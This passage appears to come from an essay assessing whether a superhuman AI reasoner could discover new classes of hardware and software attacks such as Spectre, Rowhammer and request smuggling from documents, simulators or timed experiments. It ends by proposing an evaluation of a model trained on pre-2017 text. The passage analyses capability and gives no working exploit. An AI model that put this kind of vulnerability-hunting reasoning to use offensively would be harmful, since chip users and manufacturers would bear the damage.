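Redesigning the experiment cuts the search to 20 minutes. A test of one candidate in a million gives almost no information, because it almost always fails. Testing half of the list at once yields a full bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide under the limit Yudkowsky describes, and 20 such tests can identify one candidate in a million. Real experiments are rarely this tidy, but some come close. Once TRRespass had established that one memory chip's defence could track four rows, defeating it did not require a search through thousands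 of patterns.

Discovery is easier than the model predicts when several candidates work. Kettle's search had many right answers, since his 30,000 triggers exposed about 700 vulnerable targets. If ten attacks in the list of a million worked, the average time to find the first would fall from 347 days to about 63. Unreliable tests make discovery harder than the model predicts, because a single false negative, such as Fogh's in 2017, can remove the right answer from the list.

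The model also leaves out how someone thinks of the million candidates. If they all belong to known classes, testing them will not turn up a new class. The model therefore describes the search for variants and instances better than it describes the discovery of a class.

### What documents alone could reveal

With only documents, a superhuman reasoner would do best on software whose source code is public. Besides individual mistakes, it could find assumptions that one part of a system makes and another breaks. Request smuggling came from such a disagreement between servers, and 100 servers make 4,950 pairs, more than any human has studied closely. A reasoner that could hold all the code in mind at once could compare every pair, and also every combination of a compiler, a library and an operating system. If undiscovered classes of software attack exist, many of them probably come from such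 mismatches. The reasoner could do much the same for published cryptographic designs, where the 1996 fault attack took only a few lines of algebra.

Reasoning alone would have much more trouble with undocumented designs. The manufacturer's engineers can look up the facts, but an outsider has to infer them from patents, optimisation guides, lists of known errors and other people's measurements. Several possible designs will often fit all the published information. The outsider could then say which of these designs an attack would work on and estimate the odds that it works on the real chip. That would be enough to warn the manufacturer, but an attacker would still have to test a chip.

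Open processor designs remove much of this difficulty. In BOOM, for example, a reader can follow a discarded instruction through the design cycle by cycle and see what it leaves behind. BOOM's designers worked independently of Intel, yet BOOM has the known forms of both Spectre and Meltdown, which suggests that these leaks follow from common ways of building fast processors. A reasoner that found a new leak in one open design would therefore have good reason to suspect it in closed commercial chips, though it could not be sure that any particular chip had it.

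Simulators can replace some experiments, because running one is computation rather than measurement. How many they can replace depends on what they model. A simulator that models only the instruction set has no caches or timing, so Spectre cannot appear in it. One built from a processor's full source code includes every instruction that the processor runs and then discards, and it can reveal leaks that nobody expected. But its stored bits change only when they are overwritten, so it cannot produce Rowhammer. That would require simulating the charge in each memory cell, using figures for materials and distances that manufacturers keep secret. A simulator written from the DRAM standards has the same gap, because the people who write it assume that the memory works.

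Kelly's remark about checking simulations is therefore right, but it matters more for some attacks than others. The source code of a digital circuit defines how the circuit should behave, and the manufacturer tests each chip against it. But a simulation of leaking charge relies on approximations that people must check against measurements of real cells. Speed is a smaller problem. Simulating a whole processor in software is often more than 100,000 times slower than running the chip, but a Spectre attack takes so few instructions that a search can still succeed within a day, as the search of BOOM did.

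Published measurements may be the most promising material for someone who has no machine to experiment on. The C shell crash of 1989 and the timings of forbidden reads from 2013 were both in print years before anyone recognised the attacks they made possible. In both cases the experiment had been done and the missing step was interpretation. Many thousands of papers cover processor and memory behaviour, and it would be surprising if none contained another such result.

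A reader would still see only what the experimenters chose to publish. They usually report averages, leave out runs that look faulty, and drop effects they cannot repeat. An unknown effect may well look like a faulty run, as may have happened in Fogh's test. A superhuman reader would therefore learn much more from the raw data than from the papers, but little of that data is public.

### What a timed program could add

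A much better reasoner with ordinary machine access could settle most of the questions that the documents leave open. It could test a conjecture about a processor in seconds, look at individual runs as well as the average, and try the next conjecture immediately. It would also have more instruments than the description suggests, such as the performance counters that guided Ormandy's search. It could rent time on cloud computers to compare many kinds of chip without buying any.

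The known processor attacks suggest that such a reasoner could have found both forms of Spectre, Meltdown and the later buffer leaks years before people did, with perhaps a few weeks of testing. It could plausibly find more leaks of the same kind in present-day chips, including ones that depend on interrupts or on several programs running at once, which most automatic searches have excluded. It might also find a class with a different cause, but nobody can estimate how likely that is, because it depends on how many undiscovered causes exist.

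A researcher with only ordinary access to a computer cannot detect effects that don't change timing, hardware counters or the results of programs. For example, discovering that the current a computer draws reveals a key requires some instrument that measures current. Some physical effects, such as Rowhammer, can be found with ordinary access because a program can cause them and read the resulting damage.

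### Laboratories, old recordings and uneven chips

Someone limited to old recordings can discover only effects that the recordings contain. If somebody in 1990 had recorded a smart card's current through thousands of encryptions and kept the outputs, a good enough statistician could have discovered Kocher's differential power analysis from that archive and extracted the key without touching a card. An archive of ordinary memory use would not have revealed Rowhammer. Normal programs almost never open one row more than 100,000 times between refreshes, so the archive would not contain the errors.

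Manufacturing variation also limits what reasoning could predict. Chips from the same production line differ slightly, and an attack on memory depends on the weakest cells. A two-gigabyte module has about 17 billion cells. If one in a billion is weak enough to attack, the module has about 17 of them, which may be all an attacker needs. A theory could describe the typical cell very accurately and still be wrong about the weakest one in a billion. Manufacturers would have to measure billions of cells to check its predictions about these. Even a perfect theory would give only the odds that a cell would fail, not which cells in a given module would.

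This matters less for discovering a class than for carrying out an attack. To establish Rowhammer as a class, researchers had to show that many modules had some weak cells. An attacker's program can, while running, look for the weak cells in a particular machine. Variation does make a single negative result unreliable, since Seaborn and Dullien saw no flips in some of the laptops they tested.

If the reasoner could also run new laboratory experiments, its main advantage would be choosing them well. For example, the RowPress experiment came in 2023, but nothing obvious about the equipment of 2014 prevented it, and a better designer of experiments might have run it then.

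### Does hindsight make attacks look deducible?

Hindsight weakens all these judgements about what a perfect reader could have deduced, because it is easy to pick out the facts that point to an attack once the attack is known. If the same documents supported a hundred equally plausible ideas and two of them were right, only those two would have left a record. A reader at the time would have had to choose among all hundred.

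The general arguments have this weakness too. *Think Twice* points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon. Amodei observes that scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He concludes that many such discoveries are waiting for someone clever enough to make the connection. He may be right, but bacteria have many odd features, and most have not become tools.

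In 2005, a reader who suspected that discarded work leaves traces in the cache had equal reason to suspect other shared parts of the processor. Later research found leaks through predictors, internal buffers, dividers and the messages between cores. A general suspicion of shared parts would have been right often enough to justify a lot of testing, so the objection is weak in the case of Spectre.

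This objection is stronger for Rowhammer. A well-informed reader in 2011 who suspected that memory cells disturb one another would probably also have guessed that the leakiest cells fail first and that heat causes many more failures. The 2014 measurements contradicted both guesses. A reader who was right about the disturbance but wrong about both details would probably have been partly lucky. Even this test somewhat overstates how well the reader could have predicted attacks, because researchers who examine part of a chip and find no leak seldom publish that result.

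Predictions written down before the answer was known are better evidence. Kocher warned in 1996 that a device's power consumption might reveal what it tries to hide, a year before he measured this. Solar Designer correctly named the way to defeat his own patch before anyone had published an attack, and CheckMate predicted a leak that a test confirmed three years later. But Solar Designer also wrongly thought that attackers would be unable to chain several function calls, and the 1995 warning by Sibert and colleagues was too broad to count as a prediction of any particular attack. These few cases cannot provide a success rate, because people mostly write down ideas they already believe in.

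A fairer test would hide the answer from the model and count its failed proposals too. Kettle's protocol ruler was a small example, because he had never published the technique, and the first models he tried nearly always missed it. In a larger version, researchers could ask a model trained only on text from before 2017 for, say, the 50 most likely undiscovered attacks on processors, and then check every proposal on chips of that time. They would have to avoid putting hints in the request, which is difficult for anyone who knows about Spectre. The share of proposals that worked would be the first real measurement of how far reasoning can narrow the list of possible attacks before anyone runs a test.
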